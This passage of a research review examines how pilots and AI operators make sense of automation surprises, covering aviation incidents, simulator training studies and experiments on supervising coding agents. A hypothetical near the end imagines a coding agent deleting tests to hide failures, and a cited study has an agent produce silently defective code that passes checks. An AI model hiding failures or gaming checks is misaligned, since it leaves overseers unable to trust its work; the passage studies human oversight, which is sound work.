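Then a second message reported a failure in the system that detects wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The pilots discussed the message but still could not see any difference between their airspeed displays. The autothrottle then added power and the aircraft began to climb. The captain disconnected the autothrottle and the autopilot and flew by hand.

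Disconnecting them also blanked the altitude on the instrument panel. Neither pilot could remember which altitude air traffic control had assigned, so they had to ask again and write it down. The captain estimated that the confusion lasted three to four minutes, and told the interviewers that "there was no common sense in the whole system".

In the model's terms, the crew first preserved their frame of a normal descent by blaming the warning system. The wind shear message made them question that explanation and look for another. Other interviewees said that several symptoms together make a problem easier to identify, but the symptoms in this case did not suggest a common cause. When the aircraft left its intended path, the captain took over without having found a frame that fitted.

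Rankin and colleagues did not study what the automation could have told the pilots that would have helped, and the published case doesn't identify the fault, so any answer is analysis, not a finding. The first warning appeared because the sensors disagreed. The pilots already knew this, which is why the matching displays were so puzzling.

A better explanation would have connected the three events. If the autothrottle and the wind shear system were both using unreliable airspeed data, a message could have stated this and listed the instruments that did not depend on those data. The crew could then have decided to fly by hand before the aircraft started to climb. The message would not have needed to identify the broken part, and reporting that the cause was uncertain would have been safer than naming the wrong sensor.

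### A fuel leak that did not exist

In another case, a fuel imbalance warning appeared while the captain was out of the cockpit. The first officer found that one wing tank held 600 kilograms less fuel than the other. He decided that the aircraft had a fuel leak and took out the checklist for leaks. When the captain returned, the first officer told him this, and both were soon convinced that there was a leak.

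The crew worked through the checklist, looked for evidence of a leak, and shut down an engine that had nothing wrong with it. The fault was a damaged cross-feed valve, part of the system that lets an engine use fuel from the tank on the other side. The crew never noticed that the fuller tank still held as much fuel as it had before take-off.

An example with invented numbers shows why that tank mattered. Suppose each tank starts with 5,000 kilograms of fuel, the two engines together burn 600, and the damaged valve makes both draw from the left tank.

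| Situation | Left tank | Right tank | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 4,700 kg | 4,700 kg | 0 kg | 9,400 kg |
| Leak of 600 kg from the left tank | 4,100 kg | 4,700 kg | 600 kg | 8,800 kg |
| Both engines using the left tank | 4,400 kg | 5,000 kg | 600 kg | 9,400 kg |

The leak and the valve fault produce the same imbalance. The crew could have told them apart by checking the total fuel or by noticing that the right tank was still full.

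The first officer elaborated his frame by collecting more evidence for a leak, and he preserved it by not considering other causes, although the checklist included steps to rule them out. One interviewee said that "checklists and procedures encourage you to keep moving, not to understand the problem". The captain heard about a leak before he had looked at the fuel figures himself, and Rankin and colleagues think this may have kept him from suggesting other explanations.

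Here too, any claim about what would have helped is an inference. The imbalance warning was accurate, and a message with the cause, 600 kilograms less fuel in one tank, would have been too, but neither would have given the pilots a reason to doubt that there was a leak. A useful explanation would have included an observation that did not fit a leak, either that the engines' consumption accounted for all the missing fuel or that the level in the fuller tank had not dropped since take-off.

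The crew needed this information before they shut down the engine. If the cockpit had electronic checklists, opening the leak checklist would show which frame the crew had adopted, much as the foil in a why-question does. The system could then display the total fuel beside the expected total when the comparison mattered most.

### Giving up the search

A third crew could not explain their problem either, but found a reasonable course of action. Just after takeoff on a long night flight, they engaged the autopilot and it disconnected after about five seconds. The checklist instructions were to adjust the aircraft's trim and engage the autopilot again. The trim was already correct, and each time they re-engaged the autopilot, it disconnected within seconds.

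The pilot monitoring then noticed that the indicator for the left landing gear was green and red at once, as it would be while the wheels were still moving. The pilot flying levelled off at about 5,000 feet and flew by hand. He left his seat to check the circuit breakers at the back of the cockpit, while talking to technicians and air traffic control, but found nothing wrong. He was tired, and continuing might have meant flying the whole route manually. The crew decided to return to the airport and land.

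They had questioned their frame, looked for another and given up. The pilot later learned that a sensor had probably kept the aircraft in ground mode, in which its systems behave as though it were still on the runway.

The crew did not need to know this to make a cautious decision. They had clear weather, an aircraft they could fly by hand and an airport nearby, so returning was sensible whatever had caused the disconnections. The decision to shut down an engine, by contrast, depended on choosing the right explanation from several possible ones.

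An explanation would still have been useful. If a message had shown that the autopilot was disconnecting because the aircraft was in ground mode, the crew might have connected this with the odd landing gear indicator. This is again analysis. They might well have returned anyway, because a faulty sensor could affect other systems. In that case, the message would have changed their frame but not their actions, and a researcher who looked only at their actions would have missed the change.

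Interviewees disagreed about when pilots should take manual control. Some thought they should do so whenever the automation confused them. Others said it was often better to "sit on your hands" and let the automation handle the situation. Rankin and colleagues cite accident reports that support both views. Investigators praised a Qantas crew's manual flying after faults upset their aircraft, but suggested that an Air Canada crew's manual intervention had contributed to an incident when their aircraft met another's wake.

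Switching to flying by hand also leaves the original problem unsolved. The crew may still not know what else has failed, and will have less time to find out. Stopping an AI agent halfway through changing a set of files has a similar limitation.

### What pilots can remember

Interviews provide information that flight recorders cannot. A recorder would show when the captain in the airspeed case disconnected the autopilot, but not that he had first trusted the system and looked for something he had missed. His account also gives the warnings in the order he remembered them and explains how he interpreted them.

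However, he had been tired and confused, so his estimate of three to four minutes may be inaccurate. Pilots may also unknowingly change their accounts once they know the cause. The crew with the autopilot problem noticed the strange landing gear indicator, but the pilot may have remembered it so clearly because he later heard about ground mode. He might have left out another odd indication that turned out to be unrelated.

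The sample is biased because pilots can describe only surprises they eventually noticed, and are more likely to remember striking ones. Experienced instructors may also interpret a problem differently from new first officers. The paper does not measure whether two analysts would have labelled the cases the same way, or report how many of the 48 cases belonged to each kind of difficulty.

Pilots' accounts are good evidence that these difficulties occur, but not that a different display would have prevented them. A pilot may sincerely believe that one more message would have prevented the problem, but nobody can test that by repeating the flight with the message added.

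### Complacency or sensemaking?

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker used pilots' recollections to examine whether complacency or sensemaking better explained why automation surprises people. Their data came from the survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that de Boer and Hurts had used to estimate how often such surprises happen.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency model, operators trust the machine too much and stop checking it. This tendency grows as long as nothing goes visibly wrong, which is called "learned carelessness". The model measures operators against an ideal of how they should have divided their attention. De Boer and Dekker used the crew-aircraft model to represent the sensemaking view.

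De Boer and Dekker recruited pilots through their professional association, pilots' websites and briefings before flights. Respondents had a median of 7,500 flight hours. The questionnaire asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described such an event. The researchers compared the models' predictions with the answers on three points.

| Point of comparison | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
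|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trust | One contradiction may reduce trust considerably | Trust need not fall | 59% reported no change |
| Who discovered the surprise | An alert or a colleague is important | The pilot can notice without either | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% through an alert and 5% through a colleague |
| Cause | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation | 63% named a system malfunction |

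They concluded that the sensemaking model fitted better on all three points, but their test was too weak to show which model fitted better. Their data do count against the idea that one surprise usually destroys a pilot's trust. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust), only 9 per cent chose 4 or higher.

The statistics show only that pilots did not spread their answers evenly across the available options. The test for who had discovered the surprise would have been just as significant if 89 per cent had credited an alert. The sensemaking model's prediction that trust would not necessarily fall was also easier to meet, since it is compatible with almost any result. Forty-one per cent of the pilots reported losing at least a little trust.

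The wording of the questionnaire may have increased the number of pilots who reported noticing the problem themselves, because someone asked to recall exclaiming "What is it doing now?" is likely to think of a moment when she saw the aircraft do something odd. A pilot who noticed the problem herself could still have been complacent, if she had trusted the automation too much beforehand and noticed too late.

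The pilots' answers about what caused the surprises are the hardest to interpret. Pilots most often cited a system malfunction, which supports the sensemaking model only if De Boer and Dekker are right to interpret that answer as a lack of understanding.

The paper's percentages also appear to have different bases. Pilots could give several causes, and gave 315 for the 180 events. Thirty-eight pilots mentioned too much trust or complacency, which the paper reports as 12 per cent. That is a share of the 315 answers, and as a share of the 180 events it would be 21 per cent. The paper reports 19 per cent for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, which seems to be a share of events. If so, pilots mentioned too much trust slightly more often than too little knowledge.

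Pilots also rated how often each factor contributes to automation surprises in general, and their ratings slightly favoured the sensemaking model. On a six-point scale, lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust 2.9. But pilots may find it easier to admit a gap in their knowledge than to call themselves complacent. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reports. They also mention, though they find it somewhat far-fetched, that pilots might protect their self-esteem by remembering that they had solved the problem themselves.

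Even measuring where pilots look might not settle the question. De Boer and Dekker concede that the complacency model can also explain a pilot looking at a warning without registering it, as a lapse of attention. Both explanations could also apply to the same event. A pilot might check less often because she trusts the autopilot, then misinterpret what she sees when she does.

### Air France 447

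The pilots of Air France 447 held the nose up while the aircraft stalled, and it crashed. They left no recollections, so researchers rely on the wreckage and the flight recorders. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, BEA, used this evidence to reconstruct what the pilots did and suggest what they may have been thinking. *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) later analysed the same material to study how a very safe system can suddenly fail.

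The autopilot disconnected while the captain was on a rest break and two copilots were in the cockpit. No fault message explicitly identified the airspeed readings as unreliable. One showed a maximum speed but no minimum. According to the BEA, this could have led a crew to think the main danger was flying too fast.

The cockpit was also noisy. An alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the start of the main stall warning. The stall warning, a synthetic voice, said "stall" 75 times during the flight's last minutes. It had first sounded briefly about four seconds after the disconnection, when the airspeed readings were wrong, which may have made the pilots doubt it later.

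The flight directors, crossbars that show a pilot whether to raise or lower the nose, also gave the wrong guidance. Oliver and colleagues calculate that they were visible for about two minutes in total and indicated a climb for at least three-quarters of that time, although the pilots needed to lower the nose to recover.

The evidence fits several frames for the pilot flying. He reduced power, said he had the impression they had speed, and tried to extend the speedbrakes, so he may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, as Klein and colleagues supposed. He may also have followed the flight directors because they were among the few things that seemed consistent. At another point he applied full power, which may have been a response to the stall warning. BEA concludes that he mixed responses to overspeed and stall, but it repeatedly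 qualifies its account of his thinking with words such as "possible".

The explanation "the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings disagree" would have added little, because both copilots had remarked on the loss of reliable speed information within about ten seconds, though BEA cautions that they may not have fully understood it. Judging by the recorders, a better explanation would have needed to tell them that the protections had been lost, that their nose-up commands were slowing the aircraft, and that the absence of a stall warning did not mean they were safe. This analysis benefits from hindsight, and the pilots would have had to absorb a lot of information in less than a minute.

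BEA put more emphasis on an immediate response. It wanted crews to associate unreliable airspeed so strongly with the correct procedure that they would begin it before they understood the whole problem. The procedure's set values for pitch and engine power keep the aircraft stable while the crew investigate. A pilot can therefore follow it without a complete frame, much as the crew with the failing autopilot could return to the airport without one.

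One exchange late in the descent may have changed the other pilots' understanding. The pilot flying mentioned that he had been holding the nose up as far as it would go for some time. His colleagues could not easily see this, because each pilot on an Airbus has a separate control stick at the side of the cockpit. The captain, who had returned by then, immediately told him not to climb. Oliver and colleagues believe that the flying pilot's remark gave the other two the information they had lacked, but too late to recover. BEA, however, lists the crew's failure to diagnose the stall among the events that caused the accident. The captain wanted a different action, but his words do not establish whether he had recognised a stall.

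Hindsight makes the stall warning seem much clearer than it may have been to the pilots, who had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact. Oliver and colleagues arranged the evidence in a chronological table of 118 rows and more than 23,000 words, which three researchers studied separately. Oliver and colleagues also found errors and embellishments in many other accounts of the crash. Nearly all of those accounts relied on the same official material, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

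The BEA reduced the effect of hindsight by comparing the flight with 17 others in which similar conditions had affected the airspeed readings. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the unreliable airspeed procedure. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent, yet they survived. Distrust of the warning therefore can't explain the crash on its own; the explanation must also include the sustained nose-up commands that stalled the aircraft.

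## Simulator experiments on training for surprise

Researchers have used simulators to test whether training could help crews who are surprised, as the Air France 447 crew was. Most of the training they have tried changes how pilots react and look for information when something goes wrong.

### How stress interferes with reframing

Much of this work draws on a model of startle and surprise that Landman and colleagues published in 2017. In this model, reframing after a surprise is slow and takes effort. Stress reduces a pilot's capacity to reframe, so she is more likely to settle for a familiar frame that fits only partly.

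*Airline pilots’ perceived operational benefit of a startle and surprise management method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a pilot who cannot resolve the mismatch can feel that she is losing control, which adds to her stress. Her attention narrows to whatever might confirm the wrong frame. In data-frame terms, stress pushes her from questioning a frame towards preserving it, and eventually towards fixation.

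Startle adds a physical disturbance. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) report in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* that startle can disrupt simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise has no typical duration, and lasts longer when people have to revise their expectations. Surprise also seems to be more common. Diarra and colleagues found 4,361 reports in an American database of aviation incidents that mentioned surprise and 583 that mentioned startle, though pilots often use the two words interchangeably.

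### Practised failures and unexpected ones

Pilots regularly rehearse emergencies, but in the experiment by Casner and colleagues (2013), they did worse when the events they had practised came unexpectedly. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) add in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* that performance varied greatly between pilots, and conclude that skills memorised in training do not carry over well to real surprises.

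Landman's model suggests that this is because a pilot in a familiar exercise already knows which frame applies and only has to carry out the response, so she gets no practice in recognising the event. One pilot whom Vlaskamp and colleagues interviewed said scenarios were sometimes known in advance, and another said the same of proficiency checks. Instructors use familiar exercises because restoring the flight path is urgent when an aircraft is out of control, and they want the recovery to be automatic.

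Landman and colleagues proposed making simulator scenarios unpredictable and varied, so that pilots also practise finding the right frame. This might make pilots better at handling surprise in general, or it might just expose them to more kinds of failure and so give them more frames to draw on. The second effect seems more likely, because the Marine lieutenants improved only on the kinds of ambush they had practised. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to test pilots on a failure unlike any in the training.

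### The reset method

Another approach gives pilots something to do in the first moments after a surprise. A major European airline has taught its pilots a "reset" since 2017. It has five steps, which pilots can use selectively:

1. Announce a reset.
2. Press back into the seat, to avoid fixing on one cue.
3. Breathe in from the abdomen and out slowly.
4. Tense and relax the shoulders and arms.
5. Check how the other pilot is doing.

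The crew then call out everything they observe before drawing any conclusion, so that they share data before proposing a frame. For example, a pilot reads out the fuel quantities rather than saying "fuel leak", which would give her colleague a frame.

Vlaskamp and colleagues report that earlier simulator studies found better decision making with methods of this kind. To learn how the reset worked in service, they interviewed ten of the airline's pilots, who averaged 7,950 flight hours. All ten were positive about it. One said that after a reset "we noticed a warning light that we didn't notice before". Pilots seldom did all the steps, and hardly anyone tensed and relaxed their muscles. They valued checking on their colleague most. One pilot who did so found the colleague still absorbed in the event, and believed that the two would have kept working separately if the pilot hadn't asked.

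The main obstacle was the urge to act. Pilots felt that a reset wasted time, and one admitted that he had acted at once and forgotten to think. Pilots under more stress need the reset more but find it harder to begin, which Vlaskamp and colleagues call the "startle paradox". Some pilots were also reluctant to admit to being startled because they feared seeming incompetent. Others doubted that they could fit a reset into an emergency descent, when they must put on oxygen masks and perform several actions from memory.

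The pilots saw no real benefit for automation surprise. One thought that in 90 per cent of such cases the crew are fully aware and had just expected something else. If he is right, these crews are calm enough to think but have the wrong frame, and breathing exercises will not give them a better one. Calling out observations might still help them find one, but the interviews do not cover that step separately.

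Ten interviews are weak evidence that the method works. Seven of the ten pilots were instructors, who may be more committed to it than their colleagues. Some pilots described the effects of surprise but said they had not used the reset because they weren't really surprised. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. They also present the interviews as support for Landman's model, but they sorted the pilots' comments into the parts of the model, which shows only that the comments fit the model.

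Another way to reduce stress is to train pilots in mindfulness beforehand. Mohrmann (2026) discusses a case study of such training in *Why we need more showers in the aircraft* and reports only tentative signs that it helped crews in ambiguous situations.

### Searching better and being told more

The reset changes what pilots look at and when they settle on an explanation, but it doesn't add to the information the aircraft displays. Sometimes that would be enough. If the crew who shut down a healthy engine had read out both tank levels before naming a cause, they might have noticed that the fuller tank had lost no fuel since take-off.

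An explanation from the machine can supply a missing fact, but a pilot whose attention has narrowed may not take it in. The operator of a coding agent could first list what has changed and what has not, then ask the agent for its reasons.

### Crews that looked ahead and crews that got stuck

After its interviews with pilots, the Man4Gen project ran two simulator experiments in which crews had to work out a confusing situation for themselves. Woltjer and colleagues analysed recordings of both experiments and sorted each crew's activities into four levels: setting goals (such as which airport to use), planning, carrying out tasks, and operating the controls. Separately, industry experts had listed the actions they wanted to see and scored each crew by the share of those actions it performed.

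In the first experiment, 12 crews approached an airport in a Boeing 747. A change in the wind forced them to break off the landing, and the autopilot then failed to follow the heading they had set. Finally, a bird strike stopped one engine and damaged two more, which surged until the crew reduced their power.

The crews that scored well moved often between the levels. One evaluated the engines, acted, evaluated them again and then summarised the situation. It scored 71 per cent for managing the engines. Another crew discussed the engines at length but did little, and scored 29 per cent. A third crew acted immediately and turned back towards the runway so early that it left itself short of time. It scored 14 per cent for the engines and 13 per cent for the second approach. One crew recovered from a poor start, scoring 29 per cent for the engines, then giving itself more time and scoring 75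 per cent for the approach.

The second experiment began with a departure from Amsterdam in an Airbus A330. The oil temperature in one engine rose, and then a lightning strike damaged the thrust control of the other engine and made the automatic thrust system unreliable. Returning to Amsterdam would be convenient for the airline, but approaching thunderstorms made it increasingly risky.

Four of the nine crews in the published comparison scored highest for looking ahead. They gathered information about other airports early and landed in Brussels. The other five headed for Amsterdam. Some of these focused too long on the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to the airport, where the storm surprised them again. Others chose Amsterdam quickly, with little information. One of the five tried to land there twice before diverting to Brussels.

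In the middle part of the flight, the researchers counted 90 planning activities for the Amsterdam crews and 23 for the Brussels crews. Much of this planning concerned the next few minutes. A crew can therefore work hard on a problem without questioning its frame, in this case that the flight would end where it had begun. Woltjer and colleagues conclude that the ability to reframe quickly after a surprise appears to be decisive.

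Their evidence for this is suggestive, but the comparison is partly circular because not landing at Amsterdam was one of the six actions that counted as looking ahead. Without that item, the lowest-scoring Brussels crew and the highest-scoring Amsterdam crew both score three out of five. Some crews may also have reframed sooner and flown better because they were more capable, so the study cannot show that teaching crews to reframe would improve their flying.

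### Training crews in a sensemaking strategy

Man4Gen also tested such training in 2015. Mohrmann and Field (2017), in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*, a paper they revised in 2026, report the results. They argue that the usual decision aids take pilots in a straight line from diagnosis to action, which works when a failure is single and recognisable. Their strategy has six phases:

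1. Stabilise the flight path.
2. Deal with immediate threats.
3. Make a short-term plan.
4. Identify the situation.
5. Perform appropriate actions.
6. Make a long-term plan.

The first three phases are meant to give crews time, and crews should normally need them only once. Crews then repeat the last three as they learn more. In phase 4, they name what they are certain of, what they are unsure of and what worries them. In phase 5, they choose actions that are informative as well as safe, and check what they have learned from each one.

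Fourteen crews flew the scenario with the oil temperature and the lightning strike. Three had no training. Seven received a briefing document, a two-hour session with case studies, practice on a simulated fuel leak, and a reference card. Four received the same training plus a new display, the Risk Information System. The researchers scored the crews on 30 desirable actions and decisions, and recorded when each crew showed any of 23 behaviours from the six phases.

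The averages and medians below come from the published results for each crew. The times include periods when a crew worked on several phases at once.

| | No training (3 crews) | Training only (7) | Training and display (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance score | 65% | 65% | 74% |
| Dealing with immediate threats | 3 min | 6 min | 3 min |
| Identifying the situation | 25 min | 16 min | 26 min |
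| Performing appropriate actions | 33 min | 26 min | 46 min |
| Long-term planning | 22 min | 16 min | 35 min |

The groups did not differ clearly in performance, but the training alone had almost the opposite of its intended effect on behaviour. Trained crews spent significantly longer than untrained crews on immediate threats, one of the phases they were supposed to finish quickly. There was also weak evidence that they spent less time identifying the situation.

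Even the significant difference may be small in practice. Nobody can see exactly when a crew starts or stops thinking about a threat, so Mohrmann and Field counted each observed behaviour as three minutes of activity unless another of the same kind followed within that time. Three extra minutes could therefore come from one extra remark or action. When they divided overlapping time between phases, the difference from the untrained crews shrank to 41 seconds.

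The crews with the display spent about 20 minutes longer on actions and 19 minutes longer on long-term planning than those with training alone, but neither difference remained significant after the correction for overlapping activities. Mohrmann and Field suggest that the display may have taken over some of the work, letting crews do several things at once, which is possible but untested.

The researchers also tested whether crews that behaved more as the strategy recommends performed better, regardless of group. Sixteen correlations had p-values below 0.05. For example, crews that spent more time on short-term planning managed their route worse (a correlation of −0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.004), and crews that cycled more through the last three phases managed it better (0.48, p = 0.028).

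None of the 16 results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. With 43 measures of behaviour and five of performance, there were 215 correlations, and about 11 would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no behaviour was related to performance. The correction limits the expected share of false findings among the results that count as significant. In a set of 30 tests, the smallest p-value must be about 0.0017 or lower to pass by itself, so even 0.004 was too high. The 16 results also overlap heavily, because many of the measures are different versions of the same data.

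The pattern agrees with what Woltjer and colleagues saw, but this is not independent support. Nine of the crews appear to be the same ones, since their numbers and the scenario match. If so, the group that looked ahead and landed in Brussels included three of the seven trained crews and one of the two untrained crews. Thirteen of the 16 correlations concern route management, and crews earned points for that by discussing the weather and other airports, which is a kind of planning. The same researcher scored both behaviour and performance from the recordings, though a second specialist checked each.

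Mohrmann and Field conclude that they cannot show that the training was effective. They attribute this partly to how short it was. Most crews remembered the strategy only midway through the scenario, and some then went back over steps they had already taken. The strongest crews might also have ended up in the untrained group by chance. The researchers recommend longer training, more crews, and testing the same crews before and after training.

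### Training and a display together

This is the only one of these experiments that combined training with a better display, and it cannot separate their effects. No crews had the display without the training. Only the A320 simulator in Braunschweig had the display, while the crews with training alone apparently all flew the A330 simulator in Amsterdam. The four crews with the display scored higher on average, but the difference could come from the display, the simulator, the aircraft or the crews themselves. A clearer test would use one simulator and randomly assign crews to training, the display, both or neither.

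Unlike training, the display could show how risky each phase of the flight would be and why. One page marked landing as the most dangerous phase and listed a reduced climb rate as a reason. Other pages described the cause of a risk and suggested points to consider, worded to discourage crews from simply following instructions.

This is closer to an aid for reframing than to an answer to a why-question. A crew preoccupied with a hot engine could learn from it that the hardest part of the flight was still to come. But the researchers had drawn the pages in advance for this scenario and changed them as events occurred. A working system would have to assess the risks of failures that its designers had not foreseen. The experiment also scored crews' actions but not their beliefs, so it does not show whether the display changed anyone's frame.

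## Studies of people working out what an AI system is doing

Studies with AI systems can measure beliefs more directly than the simulator experiments did, because researchers can stop the task and ask people what they expect the system to do next. To find out whether an explanation leads people to reframe, an experiment would need four parts:

1. **A known wrong frame.** The researchers have to know what each person believes about the agent before the surprise. They can ask, or they can create the belief, as Dunbar did when he first taught his students about genes that switch enzyme production on.
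2. **An anomaly.** The agent does something that conflicts with the frame, although people could still explain it away.
3. **A control condition.** The researchers choose at random who receives the explanation. The others receive nothing, or an equally long true statement that fits both the wrong frame and the right one.
4. **A measure of changed understanding.** Before and after the explanation, people predict what the agent will do in new situations where the two frames lead to different predictions.

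Suppose an operator thinks her coding agent deletes tests to hide failures, when it deletes tests that the project notes list as obsolete. Two new situations would let her tell which frame is correct.

| New situation | Prediction if the agent hides failures | Prediction if it removes obsolete tests |
|---|---|---|
| A test on the obsolete list passes | It keeps the test | It deletes the test |
| A test that is not on the list fails | It deletes the test | It keeps the test and looks for the fault |

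If her predictions move from the middle column to the right-hand one, she has reframed. If she can only repeat that the three deleted tests were obsolete, she has learned the answer but may still expect the same behaviour as she did before. The researchers should also include people who start with the right frame, to check that the explanation doesn't lead them to abandon it.

The closest studies each leave out at least one of the four parts, so none of them tests reframing directly.

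Ratings of satisfaction or trust are easier to collect than the predictions but cannot replace them. The motorway driver could have found "lane ahead clear" equally satisfying whether or not she changed her frame. Successful reframing can also either raise or lower trust. An operator who discovers that the tests were obsolete should probably trust her agent more, while one who discovers that it was hiding failures should trust it less.

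### Explaining a robot's failure

Before 2025, most of the relevant experiments used robots, games or models that made single predictions. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied people without technical training who had to help a robot after it stopped. In a simulated kitchen, the robot was supposed to move an object, such as a milk carton, from the dining table to the counter, but one of six faults prevented it.

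The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who diagnosed every fault correctly without help, assuming they were not novices. The other 70 watched three successful runs, then six failures without any explanation, and named the cause and a solution for each failure. They then did the same for 12 more failures under one of five conditions, with 13 to 15 people in each. The table shows what they learned when something was hiding the object.

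| Condition | What participants learned |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because something hid it from view |
| Failed action and history | It had finished scanning, but could not find the object |
| All three | It had finished scanning, but could not find the object because something hid it from view |

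People scored higher on naming the cause when they had explanations with context than when they had no explanation (p = 0.0012) or explanations without context (p = 0.014). Explanations with context also helped people name a solution, compared with no explanation (p = 0.007). Mentioning the last successful action helped too, but its overall effect on naming solutions was not significant.

The explanations that worked best stated the cause that people were then asked to name, so part of the improvement shows only that they had read the text. Naming a solution took a further step, such as realising that someone should move whatever was in the way. Explanations that gave only the failed action worked less well, which fits the earlier argument about why-questions. "The robot could not find the object" is true whether the object is hidden or missing, so it gives people no reason to prefer one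 cause to the other.

In a second experiment, with 41 people and a simulated office, a trained model wrote the explanations. They improved people's ability to name causes about as much as the hand-written ones did. For solutions, the improvement over no explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could have missed differences between the two kinds of explanation.

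Neither experiment tested whether people could notice a failure, because the robot had visibly stopped. Das and colleagues did record what participants thought before receiving any explanations, which is close to the first part of a reframing test. But they compared overall scores and did not track whether particular wrong beliefs changed. Participants also had an explanation for every later failure, so it is unknown whether they could have diagnosed the next failure without one.

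### Reviewing games and testing hypotheses

When an agent plays a long game, people have to find its bad decisions themselves. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) studied how people look for these decisions in StarCraft, a fast strategy game. Participants watched recorded games that they could rewind or slow down. The recordings did not identify the players, so the researchers could tell participants that one player was an AI agent. The researchers wanted to know what people who understand such games need explained, in what order, and how much time and effort it takes them to find out.

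Jonathan Dodge and colleagues later adapted the Army's after-action review to game-playing agents. In the review, people discuss what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. The first question is useful for studying frames because people have to state their expectations before they explain the result.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a newer tool based on the same kind of review. The tool shows synchronised video from the viewpoints of a person and an AI teammate, and a language model answers questions using a description of the mission and a timed list of events. In one example, a person sees the agent still chopping wood when they already have enough to build a house, and asks which phase of its decision tree (its set of branching rules) the agent was in.

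This question is about the agent's state, and the answer could help the person predict when the agent will stop chopping. A correct prediction would be better evidence that the person's understanding had changed than their saying the answer was helpful. But the tool relies on the person to notice the unnecessary chopping in the video.

*What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes data scientists' efforts to find out what a model has learned as a form of sensemaking with four stages. They collect examples of the model's outputs, group them, form hypotheses about its behaviour, and test those hypotheses. For instance, someone might notice several wrong captions on photographs taken at night, suspect that darkness is the cause, and test this with photographs of the same scenes in daylight.

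Cabrera and colleagues used this framework to design AIFinnity, a tool for examining models that work with images and text. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using it to choose between image-captioning models. The researchers found that the tool's workflow matched how participants thought and helped them discover and check a variety of model behaviours. However, people using a tool that leads them through four stages will tend to think in those stages. The study also had ten participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show that AIFinnity helped people correct more wrong hypotheses than another tool would have.

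Researchers still use the framework. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies the same four stages to comparing several models. Its software groups the inputs on which the models' predictions match, and analysts form and check hypotheses about those groups. The skin-cancer prototype from Zheng and colleagues suggests hypotheses itself.

All these tools let people return to the same cases as often as they like. The operator of a coding agent, however, may see an action only once, and may form a hypothesis about what the agent is doing only after it has deleted something important.

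### Noticing a defect that nobody points out

In 2026, several research groups studied people supervising language-model agents. Of these studies, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the steps between checking an agent's work and understanding what is wrong with it.

The 36 participants used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. Participants had to run a set of checks before handing in each program. The checks failed for the visible defect but passed for the silent one. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

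In one task, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, but someone could find it by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should cancel out.

The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects. The last row includes one defect in each round that someone fixed in a different way.

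| Step | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

The largest drop-off was between participants who did some extra check and those who did a relevant one. Many participants ran an existing example again or asked the agent to check its own code. They had no anomaly to question, because it would appear only when someone tried the right input. To choose that input, they needed some idea of how the program might be wrong. This agrees with the data-frame model's claim that people's frames affect which data they collect.

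In another five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant. They may have explained the result away or overlooked it, but the records do not show which.

Several things went with better detection:

- **A recent visible failure.** Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when a visible failure came immediately before, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Overall, the rate was about the same before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after one (40 per cent).
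- **Feedback and practice.** Participants saw their results after the first round, and then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, compared with 28 per cent before.
- **Programming skill.** Self-rated beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The difference between skill levels fits the model's emphasis on a person's stock of frames, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced participants. The improvement in the second round is harder to interpret. One participant said the results made him suspect "a trap in the questions". He had changed his view of the experiment but may not have understood the agent any better.

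Participants readily noticed the visible defects. But the failed checks came with a comment that revealed the problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the failed checks from that of the comment.

The study shows that confidence is a poor measure of understanding. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not.

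The silent defects resemble a risk in ordinary software work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and described a shortcut of treating test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct. A developer who took this shortcut would have accepted every silent defect in the experiment.

### Finding and explaining the wrong step

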